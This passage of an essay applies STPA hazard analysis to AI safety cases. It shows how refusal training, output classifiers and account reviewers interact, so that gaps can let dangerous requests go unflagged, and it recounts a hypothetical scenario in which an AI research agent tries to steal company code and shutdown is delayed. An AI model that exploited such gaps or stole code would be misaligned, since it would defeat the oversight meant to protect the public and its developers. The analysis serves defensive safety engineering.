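| Reviewers | Suspend an account too late | Each message looks harmless alone, and the queue is long |
| Safety team | Raises the threshold during an attack | The team mistakes a surge of flags for false alarms |

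Something like the first row has happened. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms. This gap would not have changed a miss rate measured on traffic that did pass through the classifiers. An analyst who asks when the classifier might fail to act at all has a reason to list every way to access the model.

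STPA also makes the analyst ask what information each controller has. In this company, the reviewers look at accounts that the output classifier has flagged, and the classifier checks only the model's answers. If the safety team improves the refusal training, the model refuses more dangerous requests, so the classifier finds fewer dangerous answers and flags fewer accounts. A user who asks for dangerous instructions a hundred times and is refused each time isn't flagged, so the reviewers can't tell that user from someone asking for recipes. If the next attempt succeeds and the classifier misses it, no reviewer will be watching the account.

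Multiplying the miss rates doesn't show that changing one safeguard can weaken another. If the model's miss rate falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the total seems to fall from 0.02 to 0.01. But if the reviewers now miss everything that reaches them, the total is 0.05 × 0.4 × 1, or 0.02, so the better refusal training hasn't reduced it. A company would discover the reviewers' new rate if it repeated the full test, but nothing in the formula indicates that account review needs retesting when only the model has changed. Google's accidental training penalty had a similar effect across safeguards, because it made a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor.

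Once the analyst has drawn the path, the company can fix the problem fairly simply by sending refused requests to the reviewers as well. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues has an input classifier that logs harmful requests before the model sees them, so it would continue to record suspicious users even if the model started refusing more requests.

### STPA on a published safety case

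*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) tries the method on an existing outline of a safety case. In the outline, an AI company uses an agent in its own research, and the loss to be prevented is the theft of the company's code. At the time, the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic way of identifying hazards. Mylius argues that without one, nobody can be very sure that a safety case includes everything important.

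The analysis found several unsafe control actions for each command, and Mylius traced four of them to possible causes. In one scenario, the detector catches an attempt to steal code and the shutdown command would work, but staff delay using it because the company wants to finish an urgent project. They believe extra monitoring will be enough, and the security team lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. In another scenario, a command to clear the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and nothing checks whether the memory is empty.

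Mylius concludes that STPA made explicit several causes that the outline would need to address. This is modest evidence in STPA's favour. The outline was not meant to be exhaustive, so an analyst using any systematic method would probably have found gaps, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these. The system was also hypothetical, and Mylius recommends a trial with information from a real developer. One or two people would analyse a single threat, compare their results with the company's existing list of hazards, and record how long it took. In a pilot at Google that concerned service reliability rather than AI, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

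Mylius also describes how to build a safety case from the results. The top claim is that the system is safe to deploy in a certain setting. It is supported by claims that the company has prevented each loss and, one level down, each hazard that could lead to that loss. The next levels cover the commands that prevent the hazard, the ways those commands could be unsafe, and the reasons they might become so. The lowest level is evidence about each remedy. Because the safeguards no longer have separate branches, the argument can include a reason that involves two of them, such as "reviewers see only what the classifier flags."

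The layout also makes a case easier to update. If the company changes its refusal training, it can trace which commands and feedback the change affects, and therefore which evidence may be out of date. For the invented company, that evidence would include the 0.5 for account review. *Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)* similarly calls for AI safety cases to draw on theory and methods from safety-critical industries, and works through a case about deceptive alignment and weapons capabilities.

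### Numbers, analysts and specifications

An executive deciding whether to release a model may want to know how likely a disaster is, which STPA does not estimate. Mylius replies that there is little data on the most serious AI risks and that calculations can fail for unprecedented events, so expert judgement may be the better guide. That seems right for some hazards but not all. A company can measure how often dangerous requests get past its safeguards, and it needs to know whether that rate is 0.02 or 0.001. If it has promised to keep risk below a stated threshold, it cannot show that it has done so with a list of scenarios.

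Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue, however, that confidence in a safety case cannot be reduced to a single measurement, and that an assessor should also consider the arguments against the claim and the doubts that remain. The two kinds of analysis work together well enough in the invented example. The full test gives the figure of 0.02, and STPA identifies changes, such as new refusal training or a new way to access the model, after which that figure may no longer be accurate.

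A more serious difficulty is that different analysts may produce different results. When researchers tested CAST, the counterpart of STPA for investigating accidents, experienced analysts agreed only moderately. In the example, an analyst who did not ask where the reviewers get their information would have missed the feedback path. Mylius accepts that critics may find the method subjective, and reports no measurements of how much analysts agree when they apply it to AI.

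The alternatives also depend on people. In the case by Clymer and colleagues, much of the lowest-level evidence is "expert assessment", including the evidence that the test requests are representative. Red-team results vary with the red team. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human entries from its bug bounties in every comparison it made. A miss rate based only on the human attempts would have made the classifiers look better than they were. Barrett and colleagues suggest replacing a panel of experts with language models so that others can reproduce the estimates. That would make the estimates more consistent, but models with the same blind spots might all give the same wrong number.

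The last difficulty is specific to machine learning. Leveson's examples involve software written to a specification, such as a rule about which valve to open first, whereas nobody wrote down the rules that a language model follows. Mylius answers that an analyst can still set constraints, because STPA applies to the system around the model, which includes filters, identity checks, monitoring and people. The constraint that no dangerous answer may reach a user applies to that whole system. An engineer can enforce it partly from outside the model, by blocking the answer or closing the account, without knowing how the model produced the answer.

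That answer works better for some safeguards than for others. An engineer can check that every answer passes through the classifier, or that refused requests reach the reviewers. But the classifier is usually a learned model too, and nobody can tell by inspecting it what it will classify as dangerous. The constraint is also vague, since the same facts about a virus may help a doctor or a murderer. So the company's list of test requests and its rules for grading the answers must serve as the specification. Anyone challenging the safety case should probably begin by asking who wrote that list, and whether the people who trained the classifier used the same one.
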